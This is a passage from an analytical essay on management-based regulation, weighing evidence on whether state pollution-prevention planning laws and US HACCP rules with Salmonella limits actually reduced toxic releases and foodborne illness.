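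Selection can also hide a real benefit. If companies in trouble adopt management systems to repair their reputations, adopters will start out worse than average, and a system that helps them may look useless. The British sites registered under EMAS were slightly more hazardous than the rest, so registration could have brought a small improvement even though their incident record was only equal. Neither the unfavourable studies nor the favourable ones therefore settle whether management systems work. The most informative finding in the unfavourable studies is that better procedures did not reliably come with fewer accidents.

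### When outside pressure might make a process work

A third group of scholars thinks that required safety processes can work if somebody outside the firm measures the results and can penalize bad ones. In the chicken example, suppose the regulator starts testing carcasses, which raises the chance of catching contamination to 80 percent, and increases the fine to $500,000. The expected fine is now $400,000, so slowing the line for $300,000 is cheaper than risking the fine, and a plan that finds an equally good control for $150,000 is worth having.

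Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the best-known version of this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator begins with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the firm doesn't respond, and can finally prosecute the firm or take away its licence. Most firms cooperate at the bottom, partly because they know the regulator can impose these harsher penalties. Within this scheme they propose "enforced self-regulation", under which a firm writes its own rules and monitors itself, but the regulator approves the rules and can punish the firm for breaking them. They also want public-interest groups to see what the regulator sees, so that the regulator can't quietly go easy on a firm.

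Christine Parker's *The Open Corporation* (2002) applies similar thinking to the firm's internal programme, and uses the term "meta-regulation" for government oversight of a firm's self-regulation. The firm has to evaluate whether its programme works, not just show that it exists, and give the evidence to outsiders, who can hold it responsible if the programme fails. Outsiders still need some way to tell an honest evaluation from a flattering one.

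Firms also differ in how much pressure they need. *New generation environmental policy*, an article on the shift towards process-based rules, treats them as an addition to older kinds of regulation and examines how their effects differ between "leaders" and "laggards". A leader may use a planning requirement to find improvements, while a laggard may just file a document and wait to see whether anyone objects. If so, an average effect across an industry could hide the fact that some plants improve while those that most need to do not.

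Some evidence supports the view that management systems work only under pressure. In the studies that Coglianese and Nash collected, voluntary programmes produced less encouraging results than mandates, particularly where firms had little incentive to act. Robert Kagan's research on pulp mills found that management style mattered especially because it affected how managers interpreted signals from regulators, markets and local communities. On this account, good management works partly by making a firm more responsive to pressure, and would achieve less without that pressure.

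Pressure affects people in a firm differently. Silbey and a colleague studied safety practices at several sites and found that people saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how regularly they dealt with it. For example, a safety officer who sees the inspector as an ally might use a coming visit to get money for a repair, while a production manager who sees the inspector as an obstacle might try to end the visit quickly.

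Pressure can also make the process less candid. Krawiec describes a case in which a consultant at a meeting on fair hiring asked managers for examples of gender stereotypes, and a court later admitted their remarks as evidence of discrimination. Lawyers now advise companies to avoid frank discussion in diversity training and to prepare the materials with litigation in mind. Similarly, a chemical plant's hazard analysis team has a reason to leave out a danger the plant hasn't fixed if the record is likely to become evidence against the employer. Penalizing firms for bad results is therefore safer than penalizing them for admitting problems, but regulators can't always separate the two.

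Supporters of combining a planning duty with a strict *Salmonella* limit also need to show that the duty adds something. A plant that faces such a limit already has a reason to analyse its process, and might do so without being legally required to. Perhaps the duty helps small plants that don't know where to start, or covers hazards that the tests miss.

### The points in dispute

All three views predict that firms will write plans, so high compliance rates can't show which view is right. The views differ on four predictions about harm.

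1. **Whether planning alone is enough.** Supporters expect some lasting improvement even where firms may ignore their plans. If the sceptics are right, firms will file plans while pollution follows the same trend as in places without the law. The conditional view predicts reductions mainly where neighbours, customers or regulators can see the results and react to them.

2. **Whether the process or the performance limit did the work.** Where a rule combines the two, as in American meat plants, a sceptic would credit the limit. Supporters should be able to point to improvements in hazards that no limit covers. The conditional view implies that a plan and a limit together achieve more than the limit would by itself.

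3. **Whether rare disasters respond.** Supporters designed their case around hazards like chemical explosions. But the conditional view is least optimistic here, because outsiders have few accidents to count and little except the paperwork to judge. Sceptics expect paper compliance to be at its worst for the same reason.

4. **How much depends on checking.** If required analysis works by revealing overlooked savings, it should have some effect even where inspectors rarely visit. The conditional view predicts that the effect will grow when inspectors examine conduct or results and can impose a cost, and will fade when they stop. Sceptics expect inspectors who mostly read documents to get better documents, however often they come.

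## Does a duty to plan change outcomes? Pollution-prevention laws

State pollution-prevention laws are the cleanest test of whether planning alone reduces harm. In the early 1990s, fourteen American states began to require factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, while the other states did not. Most of these laws, including the one in Massachusetts, do not require firms to carry out their plans. The Massachusetts law also sets no pollution target for individual plants, so the effect of planning does not have to be separated from that of a second rule, as it does for meat plants. If pollution fell faster in the fourteen states than elsewhere, the duty to plan is a likely cause.

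### The Toxics Release Inventory

Researchers can make this comparison because a 1986 federal law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public EPA database. A manufacturing plant that makes or uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report how many pounds of it the plant releases each year into the air, water and land. The list began with about 300 chemicals and now has more than 600. Since 1991 plants have also had to report "source reduction" projects, which prevent waste instead of treating it afterwards. Switching from a solvent to a water-based cleaner counts as source reduction, but putting a filter on a chimney does not.

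The inventory gives researchers a yearly figure for each chemical at each plant, in states with and without planning laws. However, the plants supply the figures themselves, and regulators cannot check their accuracy (Bui 2011, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*). Researchers and regulators also distrust the reports for 1987, so usable figures start in 1988. For a law passed around 1990, researchers therefore have two or three years of data from before it to check whether pollution was already falling faster in the states that passed one.

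### What happened in the fourteen states

In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, the economist Lori Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants under planning laws with changes at the rest. Bennear measured the total pounds of toxic chemicals each plant released, whether it carried out source-reduction activities, and how many chemicals it reported to the inventory.

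Releases fell by more at plants under planning laws than at other plants, and plants under these laws were more likely to undertake source reduction. Bennear's summary of the results lists no improvement in the third outcome, the number of chemicals plants reported. If the laws had mainly pushed plants just below the reporting threshold, that number should have fallen noticeably.

These results count against the strong sceptical view that firms will file their plans and pollute as before. The source-reduction result also fits the supporters' explanation that firms find changes worth making when they are required to look for them. But it is weaker evidence than the result on pounds. Managers who have just written a plan full of source-reduction options can copy them into the federal form, and may report small changes that managers elsewhere would make without reporting.

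Coglianese and Nash summarise an earlier version of Bennear's research, in which plants under planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. The average factory in Bui and Kapon's (2011) *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* released about 271,000 pounds a year before its state adopted any pollution-prevention programme. If Bennear's figure is also annual, it would equal about 22 percent of that average.

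That would be a large effect for a law that doesn't require anyone to pollute less. But a few very large polluters dominate averages like these. In Bui and Kapon's sample, the standard deviation was almost five times the average, so a gap of 60,000 pounds could come from big cuts at a few plants while the typical plant changed little. The figure also doesn't show how long the gap lasted, and supporters of these laws expect lasting gains.

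### What a plan would have to set in motion

A plan reduces pollution only if the plant then changes what it does. Two studies measure what happened after plants adopted pollution-prevention techniques. The plants may have adopted them for any reason, so the studies don't test planning mandates, but they help to show whether Bennear's result is plausible and whether it could last.

The larger study, *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases from U.S. Manufacturing Facilities* (Ranson, Cox and colleagues, 2015), examined 334,000 source-reduction projects at 21,550 facilities between 1991 and 2012. A project usually targets particular chemicals, so the researchers can compare a targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, which removes the effect of a busy or slow year. They can also compare it with the same chemical at other plants in the industry, which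 removes the effect of new industry-wide technology or regulation.

The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 16 percent on the first comparison and by 9 percent on the second. Targeted and untargeted chemicals followed similar trends in the five years before a project, so the cuts don't seem to be just the continuation of an earlier decline. But managers presumably chose projects they expected to work, and a project that a plant adopts because a planning deadline is approaching might achieve less.

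Some kinds of project worked much better than others. The estimates below come from the comparison within plants.

| Kind of project | Example | Change in releases of the targeted chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Replace an ingredient with a different chemical | −20% |
| Cleaning and degreasing | Switch from a solvent to a water-based cleaner | −15% |
| Product changes | Alter the product's design or composition | −13% |
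| Good operating practices | Improve the maintenance schedule | About −5% |
| Inventory control | Use up materials before they expire | None detectable |

Ranson and colleagues conclude that "you get what you pay for", because the effective projects also appear to be more complex and to take more resources. Cheap fixes such as better maintenance help only a little. This fits poorly with the theory behind planning laws, which predicts that most of the gains will come from such fixes.

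If each round of good operating practices cuts releases by 5 percent, a plant would need about five rounds, covering every chemical it releases, to cut its total releases by 22 percent. With average projects, it would need two or three rounds. Yet the plants in this sample, all of which reported at least one project, reported one for a given chemical only about once every four years. Bennear's figure is therefore easier to believe if the planning laws prompted some substantial projects as well as better operating practices, or if a few large plants account for much of the gap.

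### Whether the gains last

Ranson and colleagues found that the reductions lasted at least five years, which is as long as they followed each project. They contrast this with an earlier paper, *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* (Harrington, Deltas and Khanna, 2014), which suggests that the gains from adopted techniques fade within about five years.

There are reasons to give the newer study more weight. Ranson and colleagues argue that most earlier studies used fairly small samples and that none convincingly removed trends that would have lowered releases anyway. Their method also lets the laws' effect vary from year to year instead of assuming it follows a particular path.

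The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because a measured gain can fade for two different reasons. Suppose a factory cuts its releases from 100,000 pounds to 88,000 (invented figures) by changing how it rinses metal parts. Five years later, a new manager may have dropped the new method, and releases may be back at 100,000. Or the factory may still be at 88,000, but its competitors have copied the idea and caught up. A study that compares the factory with its competitors will show no remaining effect in either case, even though in the second case the improvement has spread to the whole industry.

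The same ambiguity would affect any estimate of how long a planning law works. If plants in states without a law learn from plants in states with one, the law's measured effect will shrink even while its real effect grows. To tell this copying from backsliding by the regulated plants, a researcher has to track those plants' releases over time as well as the gap between them and the other plants.

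### Planning, or the help that came with it?

States did other things to prevent pollution besides requiring plans, and some of these might explain Bennear's result. Bui and Kapon followed 6,486 manufacturing plants that reported to the inventory every year from 1988 to 2003. They estimate that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced the average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 percent.

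For that range, Bui and Kapon counted six kinds of measure as "programmes": technical assistance such as hotlines and visits from experts, educational seminars, grants, awards, filing fees, and penalties for failing to report. None of these is a planning mandate, so a state could have several without requiring any factory to write a plan. The range still often appears alongside Bennear's findings.

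Technical assistance had the clearest effect. It was associated with a fall of about 20 percent in releases of chemicals that the Clean Air Act does not regulate. A planning law could work partly by prompting managers to seek this help, in which case the assistance would account for part of the law's measured effect. Bennear's theory allows for something like this, because in it planning laws reduce releases both by changing decisions inside the plant and by getting plants and regulators to share information.

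State help alone probably doesn't explain all of Bennear's result, because it was available almost everywhere. According to Bui and Kapon, 48 states had some kind of pollution-prevention programme by May 1991, so most of Bennear's comparison plants must have been in states that offered assistance, seminars or something similar. Bennear was in effect comparing a planning duty plus other measures with other measures alone, which is close to the ideal comparison. However, states with planning laws may also have offered more or better help, which could explain part of the result.

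Bui and Kapon handle the data carefully, but their headline estimate is less secure than it may appear because it relies on very little data from before the programmes began. The effect comes from states that adopted programmes before 1990, where they estimate that releases fell by 28 percent. They found no statistically significant direct effect in states that adopted programmes after 1990. The inventory begins in 1988, so it covers almost none of the period before the early states adopted theirs. Fewer than 3 percent of the before-and-after observations in those states come from before adoption, and average releases there were slightly higher afterwards. A statistical model can still find a reduction after adjusting for the mix of plants and for national trends.

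The researchers tested for trends that began before the programmes by treating each state as if it had acted one to four years earlier than it did. They found no effect from the false dates. This is reassuring for the later states, but less informative for the 61 percent of plants whose states had acted by 1989, because their false dates fall at or before the start of the data.

The paper attributes the weak result in the later states to information that had already arrived from elsewhere. A plant's releases fell as more of its industry in other states gained access to technical help or seminars, and this effect was almost twice as large in the late-adopting states as in the early ones. The explanation is reasonable, since engineers talk to others in their industry. But an industry that was moving to cleaner technology for its own reasons would produce much the same pattern, and the model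 does not control separately for trends within each industry.

The results of this research depended heavily on the method. In an earlier draft, Bui credited the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 with cutting the average plant's releases by 65 to 76 percent. That estimate relied on a variable that changed for every plant in the country in the same year, so it is hard to separate the Act's effect from that of anything else that happened after 1990. The later version instead used the federal grants each state received, which varied between states, and found that an extra $100,000 reduced releases by 1 to 1.5 percent.

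### Whether reported pounds measure harm

All these studies depend on what plants choose to report. If plants under-report by the same proportion everywhere, comparing percentage changes is still fair. But the comparison becomes unreliable if a law changes how plants report as well as how much they pollute.

There is some evidence that this happens. Bui and Kapon found that reported releases rose by almost 22 percent in states that charged filing fees. A fee is unlikely to make a factory pollute more. The fees depended on how many chemicals a plant reported, and the researchers think the fees gave regulators another chance to examine the reports, so plants may have started to report more fully. A change in paperwork can evidently move the inventory's figures by as much as any of the pollution effects researchers are trying to detect.

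This problem could make planning laws look less effective than they are, because a factory that has to chart where its chemicals go may discover releases it had never counted. In states that gave grants, reported releases rose at first and fell later, and Bui and Kapon suggest that plants may have spent the early money on better accounting. Bennear found larger reductions despite any such effect. But a plant that wants its plan to look successful can revise an estimate downwards, and regulators can't easily detect this.

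Plants can also move waste instead of eliminating it. Shifting a chemical from the chimney to the drain does not reduce a plant's total releases, because the total includes air, water and land. But a plant that starts sending used solvent to a recycler reports lower releases even if it buys as much solvent as before. This may well be an improvement, but it does not achieve the aim of a law intended to reduce the *use* of toxic chemicals.

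Ranson and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with a broader measure that also counts waste that plants recycle, treat or burn for energy. The results were similar, so the projects they studied did reduce waste at its source. That check doesn't directly test the planning laws. Bennear found that plants under those laws also did more source reduction, though that finding relies on the plants' own descriptions of what they did.

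Substitution between chemicals is harder to rule out. Suppose a factory replaces 10,000 pounds of one solvent with 500 pounds of another that is a hundred times as toxic per pound (these figures are again invented). Its reported releases fall by 95 percent, but the danger to its neighbours rises fivefold. If the new solvent isn't on the EPA's list, the factory appears to have eliminated its pollution.

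Ranson and colleagues think swaps between listed chemicals may explain why their estimate is 16 percent when they compare chemicals within a plant but 9 percent when they compare across plants. If a plant cuts chemical A by using more of chemical B, and B is the comparison, the project looks more effective than it was. A switch to an unlisted chemical would inflate both estimates. Changes in raw materials, the most effective type of project in their study, are also the most exposed to this problem because many of them replace one chemical with another.

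Bennear measures releases in pounds, as do Bui and Kapon. That is a reasonable guide to whether factories changed what they did, but a poor guide to whether fewer people became ill, and none of these studies measures illness.

### States that were different anyway

Reported toxic releases fell by more than 45 percent nationwide between 1988 and 1994, and by more than half in 22 states. Only 14 states had planning laws, so at least eight states cut their releases by more than half without one. A big drop in a state with a planning law is therefore poor evidence that the law worked.

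Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, use an example from air pollution to show that even a comparison can mislead. Under the Clean Air Act, counties that fail to meet the national standard for sulphur dioxide face stricter rules, and concentrations fell faster in those counties than in others. But when the economist Michael Greenstone accounted for other differences between the counties, he could attribute only a small reduction to the stricter rules, and the estimate was generally not statistically significant.

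The states with planning laws may have differed from the rest in their firms as well as in the strength of their environmental activists. Bui and Kapon raise the possibility that cleaner firms prefer to locate in greener states. In their sample, plants in states that adopted programmes early released on average 78 percent as much pollution as plants in late-adopting states.

A constant difference of this kind would not bias Bennear's comparison, but a difference in *trends* would. A voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers, launched in 1998, shows how easily such a difference can arise. More than 300 firms joined and reported reductions since 1992. Jason Scott Johnston, whose research Coglianese and Nash describe, found that many of the improvements came before the launch and that the programme had at best a limited effect.

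Federal policy may also have caused trends to differ between states with and without planning laws. In the early 1990s the EPA asked more than 5,000 companies to halve their releases of 17 priority chemicals by 1995, and they met the target a year early. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) ask whether voluntary programs like this one are simply credited with reductions that firms already expected to make. Either way, if the industries that used those chemicals were concentrated in states with planning laws, releases there would have fallen faster even without those laws.

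The Clean Air Act creates the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it covers about half of all releases by weight in Bui and Kapon's sample. Researchers have sometimes used the inventory's own labels to exclude those chemicals, but the labels are unreliable. All 17 priority chemicals fall under the Act, yet Bui and Kapon found that the inventory marked only two of them as covered. After correcting the labels, they found that state programmes reduced releases of unregulated chemicals by nearly 18 percent, compared with 11 percent for all chemicals together. This suggests that federal air rules did not produce their result. It also fits the theory that firms find more when they search where regulators have not already forced them to look.

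The Massachusetts law is especially hard to judge by itself. It aims to reduce factories' use of toxic chemicals, but the federal inventory records releases and waste, so it has no national figures on use to compare with the state's. The Massachusetts totals could fall because of the plans, because manufacturers left, or because plants dropped below the reporting threshold. Comparing the fourteen states as a group with the rest is more informative, because a factory closure or local campaign in one state affects the result less when thirteen others are included.

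### Planning where the public can see the results

Bennear's study remains the best evidence that a duty to plan can reduce pollution without a duty to act. It covers many plants, has a comparison group and finds an effect on pollution itself as well as on reported activity. Some of the possible problems with the data could make the laws look less effective than they were, since better accounting could have hidden part of their effect. I think these laws more likely than not reduced releases, but I am much less confident about the size of the reduction and have almost no confidence about how long it lasted.

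Even so, the result is consistent with both the supporters' view and the view that planning works only under outside pressure. The inventory was public in every state, so residents could look up how much a local factory released whether or not it had to write a plan. Bennear therefore measured the effect of adding a planning duty where outsiders could already see the results. Managers who worry about the next year's figures have an extra reason to look for reductions, and a plan could show them where to start.

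The cleanup of the Charles River in Boston suggests that this kind of pressure can matter a great deal. The EPA set a public goal for cleaning up the river, and water quality improved significantly. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson, whose work Coglianese and Nash also describe, give much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that resulted from the goal. The planning laws had no comparable way to punish a factory for missing its own targets, but there was also a public record of pollution while they were in force.

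Bennear has since been cautious about how much these laws achieve. Bennear and Coglianese (2012), in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, group management-based rules with other flexible approaches such as emissions trading and voluntary programmes. They find that many of these approaches can work to some degree, but results vary, and they question whether gains that are "marginal and at times only potential" justify wider use. A state deciding whether to require plans would also want to compare them with spending the same money on sending engineers to factories, since technical assistance seems to reduce releases too.

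## The plan or the pathogen limit? HACCP in meat, poultry and juice

Unlike the state planning laws, the American meat and poultry rule of 1996 set a pathogen limit as well as requiring HACCP plans, so we can't simply attribute the fall in *Salmonella* in the late 1990s to the plans. The rule also required sanitation procedures and made slaughter plants test for generic *E. coli*, a marker of fecal contamination. These measures may have contributed to the fall too.

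Many accounts credit the HACCP plans. Later events partly test this, because every plant had a plan from January 2000, while the pressure to meet the *Salmonella* limit first weakened and then grew.

### A limit that an average plant could meet

FSIS tested chicken carcasses for *Salmonella* in sets of 51, usually over several weeks, and a plant passed if no more than 12 were positive. Before the rule, a survey had found *Salmonella* on 20 percent of chicken carcasses. FSIS set the limit so that a plant with that contamination rate would have an 80 percent chance of passing, as Ollinger and Bovay explain in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*.

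If a share p of a plant's carcasses carries *Salmonella*, and the samples are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(51, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(51 − k), summed over k = 0 to 12

The formula adds up the chances of finding each number of positives from 0 to 12. A plant with a true rate of 20 percent averages about 10 positives per set and passes 79 percent of the time. The formula also gives the chance of passing for cleaner and dirtier plants.

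| True share of carcasses with *Salmonella* | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three sets in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | almost zero |
| 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 25% | 48% | 14% |
| 30% | 20% | 52% |

A plant at 10 percent was almost certain to pass, so the test gave it no reason to get cleaner. A plant at 25 percent was dirtier than the old national average and still passed nearly half the time. The last column matters because FSIS took its more severe measures only after three failures in a row, and even then it let the plant keep operating.

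FSIS could tighten the limit only if contamination fell across the industry, so plants that did better than required risked a stricter limit later. Ollinger and Bovay call this a moral hazard, meaning that firms had an incentive to do less because they would face no penalty for the result.

### Did fewer people fall ill?

The most favourable estimate comes from two FSIS researchers, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, who compared illness before and after the rule. They estimated that it prevented about 190,000 cases of *Salmonella* poisoning from chicken between 1996 and 2000, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken*. That wording suggests a total for the whole period, but Ollinger and Bovay describe the figure as a fall in *annual* illnesses, which would be a much larger effect. A poultry industry newsletter, NCC Washington Report (2012), supports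 the annual reading because it describes a comparison of 2000 with 1995.

In Williams and Ebel's model, which combined disease surveillance with surveys of slaughter plants, the share of contaminated chicken carcasses fell by 56 percent between 1995 and 2000. FSIS's 2021 claim of a 56 percent drop probably rests on the same comparison.

The fall in contamination looks real. In other FSIS figures, 20 percent of carcasses were contaminated before the rule and 9.1 percent in 2000. But the comparison doesn't account for any earlier trend, and the estimated number of illnesses prevented depends on how the model links contaminated carcasses to illness. Even if every number is right, the estimate measures the effect of the whole rule, including the *Salmonella* limit.

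In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) counted illness directly and took the earlier trend into account. They searched about 200 million Medicare hospital records from 1991 to 2004 and found 27,790 that listed a *Salmonella* infection. Medicare covers about 95 percent of older Americans, so the records miss few hospital stays in that age group.

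The researchers fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the weekly hospitalisation rate, one before January 1997 and one after, and adjusted for the yearly summer peak. They expected the second line to fall more steeply. Both lines had a slope of −0.0009 per week, so the rate fell by about 4.6 percent a year both before and after the rule (e^(−0.0009 × 52) = 0.954). The test for a difference between the slopes gave p = 0.92, so the data show no sign of a change.

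The change in slope was statistically significant in only two of the nine regions, and the two changed in opposite directions. On the Pacific coast, hospitalisations were flat before 1997 and then fell by about 11 percent a year. In the division that includes Alabama and Tennessee, they had been falling by more than 8 percent a year and then stopped falling. A national rule doesn't easily explain that pattern. Chui and colleagues point out that the southern regions with high hospitalisation rates have a warm climate, more drinking water from surface sources and the densest chicken industry in the country, all of which could expose people to *Salmonella* in ways that a slaughter plant's HACCP plan can't prevent.

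This study is a useful check on the larger claims for HACCP, but it doesn't show that the rule failed. It has no control group, and the researchers accept that hospitalisations might have been higher without the rule. They also placed the change in the first week of 1997, a year before the first plants had to adopt HACCP. *Salmonella* also reaches people through eggs, vegetables and water, so an improvement in chicken would change the total only slightly.

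The two results are compatible. Chui and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.4 million *Salmonella* infections a year in the United States. A reduction of 190,000 a year would be about 14 percent of that. Spread over the eight years from 1997 to 2004, it would add less than 2 percentage points a year to the decline. The margin of error on the national trend after 1997 runs from a fall of about 1 percent a year to a fall of about 7.5 percent, so the hospital data could easily miss an effect of that size, though they make a much larger one unlikely.

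### Where "20 percent" came from

A third figure often appears in discussions of HACCP. Weinroth and colleagues write that by 2003, government economists had estimated that HACCP had reduced US foodborne illness by 20 percent. Their paper later calls this a "documented improvement in food safety outcomes".

Their source is *Managing for Safer Food*, a cost study by two economists at the Department of Agriculture, Ollinger and Mueller (2003). Ollinger and Mueller estimated that the 1996 rule raised the cost of producing meat and poultry by about 1.1 percent, more than seven times what FSIS had predicted. To compare this cost with the benefits, they assumed a 20 percent reduction in illnesses rather than measuring one.

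*An Economic Assessment of Food Safety Regulations* (Crutchfield, Buzby and colleagues, 1997) made this assumption in July 1997, half a year before the first plants had to comply. It estimated the rule's benefits if both pathogens and illness fell by 20 percent, which it called a conservative assumption. The benefits came to at least $1.9 billion over 20 years, against costs that FSIS put at $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. If pathogens fell by 90 percent, the benefits could reach about $170 billion.

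Nobody had measured the 90 percent figure either. According to FoodReview, a Department of Agriculture magazine, FSIS used it in its first assessment of the rule and dropped it after critics objected that it had no scientific basis. The final assessment used a range of 10 to 100 percent.

A real measurement may have made the 20 percent figure easier to believe. In 2003 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was reporting a 23 percent drop in bacterial foodborne illness since 1996, according to Food Engineering's *HACCP plans continue to pay off* (2003). But comparing illness rates with those in 1996 doesn't isolate the effect of HACCP.

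### Chicken after 2000

*Salmonella* became more common on chicken after every plant had a HACCP plan, which suggests that the plans were not the main reason for the early improvement. FSIS's tests found it on 9.1 percent of chicken carcasses in 2000, 12.8 percent in 2003 and 16.3 percent in 2005, according to figures in *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009).

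The size of the rise depends on the series. Ollinger and Bovay report a rise from 9 to 14 percent in one passage and from 7 to 14 percent in another. When they average the results plant by plant, the figure stays at about 12 percent from 2001 to 2006. The difference may be because FSIS tested large and poorly performing plants more often, which gave those plants more weight when it pooled all the samples. FSIS itself warned against comparing the pooled figures from year to year, because weather, season and location affect them. None of the series shows an improvement during those years.

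Meanwhile, the penalty for missing the limit had weakened. FSIS's strongest threat was to withdraw its inspectors, which closes a plant because American plants can't sell uninspected meat. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that FSIS could not withdraw them for poor *Salmonella* results. A plant could now miss the limit repeatedly and stay open if it accepted closer oversight.

The ruling alone can't explain what happened to chicken, because it applied to other meat too. Between 2000 and 2005 the share of positive samples fell from 3.3 to 1.1 percent in ground beef and from 6.2 to 3.7 percent on pig carcasses. Beef plants had another reason to improve, because since 1994 FSIS had treated raw ground beef containing the dangerous *E. coli* strain O157:H7 as adulterated, which made it illegal to sell. Controls against that strain probably removed some *Salmonella* as well. Chicken plants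 had the same kind of HACCP plan but faced no equivalent ban.

Inspectors' records of HACCP compliance gave little warning of the problem. In Ollinger and Bovay's data, which cover 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010, inspectors found fault with an average of only 3.6 percent of HACCP tasks. Ollinger and Bovay grouped the plants by past *Salmonella* record and found no significant link in any group between a plant's HACCP compliance and its test results. Compliance varied so little that a link would be hard to detect. Still, a regulator who judged these plants by their HACCP compliance would have thought the industry was doing well.

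### The threat to name plants

FSIS then began to use publicity. In 2003 it proposed publishing each plant's *Salmonella* results but withdrew the idea. In 2004 it promised closer oversight of plants that did badly. In February 2006 it sorted plants into three categories. Category 1 plants had no more than half the permitted number of positives, Category 2 plants met the limit by a smaller margin, and Category 3 plants failed it. FSIS said chicken was the only product getting worse and warned that it would favour publication unless 90 percent of plants reached Category 1. Too few did, and in March 2008 FSIS began posting the names of chicken plants in Categories 2 and 3.

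The next table groups the annual results in Ollinger and Bovay's data into these categories, including the years before FSIS introduced them.

| Years | Category 1 (at most half the limit) | Category 2 (within the limit) | Category 3 (over the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 2004–2005 | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| 2006–2007 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 2008–2010 | 89% | 10% | 2% |

The average plant's share of positive samples fell from about 12 percent in 2006 to 7 percent in 2007 and 5 percent by 2010. Much of the improvement came after FSIS threatened to name plants but before it had named any. Neither the HACCP requirement nor the limit of 12 positives in 51 samples changed in these years.

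Ollinger and Bovay tried to separate the effects of FSIS's moves. After the 2004 promise of closer oversight, only plants that had failed in the previous year improved significantly, by about 5 percentage points. The share of positive tests fell by 6 to 10 points across the industry after the 2006 warning, and by another 3 to 5 after FSIS began naming plants. These estimates add up to more than the actual fall in the average plant's rate because they are measured against a trend in which contamination would have kept rising by around 1 point a year. If contamination would have levelled off instead, the true effect was smaller.

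Plants with good or middling records improved by a further 4 to 6 points after FSIS began publishing plants' names, while those with the worst records showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the worst plants were selling to buyers who didn't much care about safety records. Most chicken plants sell to companies, and in 2000 about two-thirds had contracts with buyers that set stricter safety terms than FSIS did. A supplier to a restaurant chain could lose its contract if it was named, but a plant that competed on price might lose nothing.

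Every chicken plant faced the same announcements, so this evidence has no control group, and another change in 2006 might explain the result. FSIS made several changes that year, including sharing more genetic "fingerprints" of *Salmonella* with the CDC, which could help investigators trace an outbreak to a plant. Ollinger and Bovay doubt that this mattered much because fingerprinting was already common. They also found no effect in pig and ground-beef plants, which faced the same changes in oversight but no threat of publication. That supports their explanation, although trends in those industries differed too much from chicken for a proper comparison.

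Plants that knew they were being tested may also have taken extra care only until the set of 51 samples was complete, which took several weeks. There is some indirect evidence of this. After 2014 FSIS spread its sampling more evenly over time, and *Salmonella* rates at poorly performing plants dropped again, according to a later paper by Ollinger, Lim and Evans, in *Salmonella Control in Chickens*. If plants had been equally careful all year, the timing of the samples should have made little difference.

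### A tighter limit, and *Salmonella* since

In July 2011 FSIS cut the limit for chicken carcasses from 12 positive samples in 51 to 5. A plant where 20 percent of carcasses were positive, the old baseline, would pass the new test only 4 percent of the time. But the industry had already improved so much that most plants could meet the new limit without changing anything.

Ollinger, Lim and Evans followed 164 plants from 2009 to 2014 and sorted them into five groups by their earlier results. The three cleanest groups already met the new standard comfortably and did not change. The second-worst group improved by about 3.6 percentage points, which was only marginally statistically significant. The worst group needed to improve the most but showed no detectable response. The researchers note that FSIS has no formal way to penalize a plant for missing the limit, so failing may have been cheaper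 than complying for some plants.

They also report that the gap between the worst and best groups shrank from about 13 points in 2008–2009 to 3 points in 2012–2014, and suggest that stricter standards bring the worst plants closer to the rest. Part of that narrowing would have happened anyway, because they picked out the worst plants using results from 2007 to 2011, and some of those plants had just had a few bad years.

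Williams, Ebel and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020 with much more data. *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* summarises more than 650,000 samples that FSIS took from plants between 2000 and 2018, and compares them with about 100,000 samples from shops. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but the direction and size of the change varied from year to year and from one kind of meat to another. They conclude that the data can't identify what caused the changes. This is more cautious than the conclusion news reports drew from Williams and Ebel's earlier estimate.

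Cleaner carcasses have not brought a clear fall in illness. *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades* (Louis, Weller and colleagues, 2026) reviews progress against the federal government's ten-year targets for *Salmonella* infections. The 2010 target was to halve the 1997 rate of 13.7 recorded infections per 100,000 people. The rate rose instead, even though chicken carcasses were far cleaner in 2010 than five years earlier. It fell somewhat over the next decade but again missed the target. Figures through 2024 show no detectable progress towards the 2030 target.

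Chicken is only one source of *Salmonella*, and large outbreaks from raw vegetables and peanut butter in 2008 and 2009 pushed up the national figure. Newer laboratory tests also find infections that doctors used to miss, so recent rates may look worse than they are. Louis and colleagues warn against comparing one decade with another. But the mismatch raises doubts about the carcass test as a measure of harm. It records whether *Salmonella* is present, though some types don't make people ill. It also covers only whole birds, and in 2005 FSIS found *Salmonella* in 32 percent of its ground chicken samples, twice the rate on carcasses.

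In 2024, FSIS tried to address some of this by proposing to ban the sale of raw poultry that carried more than a set amount of *Salmonella* and at least one of the types most dangerous to people. The ban would have been similar to the rule for *E. coli* O157:H7 in beef, which dates from 1994. FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

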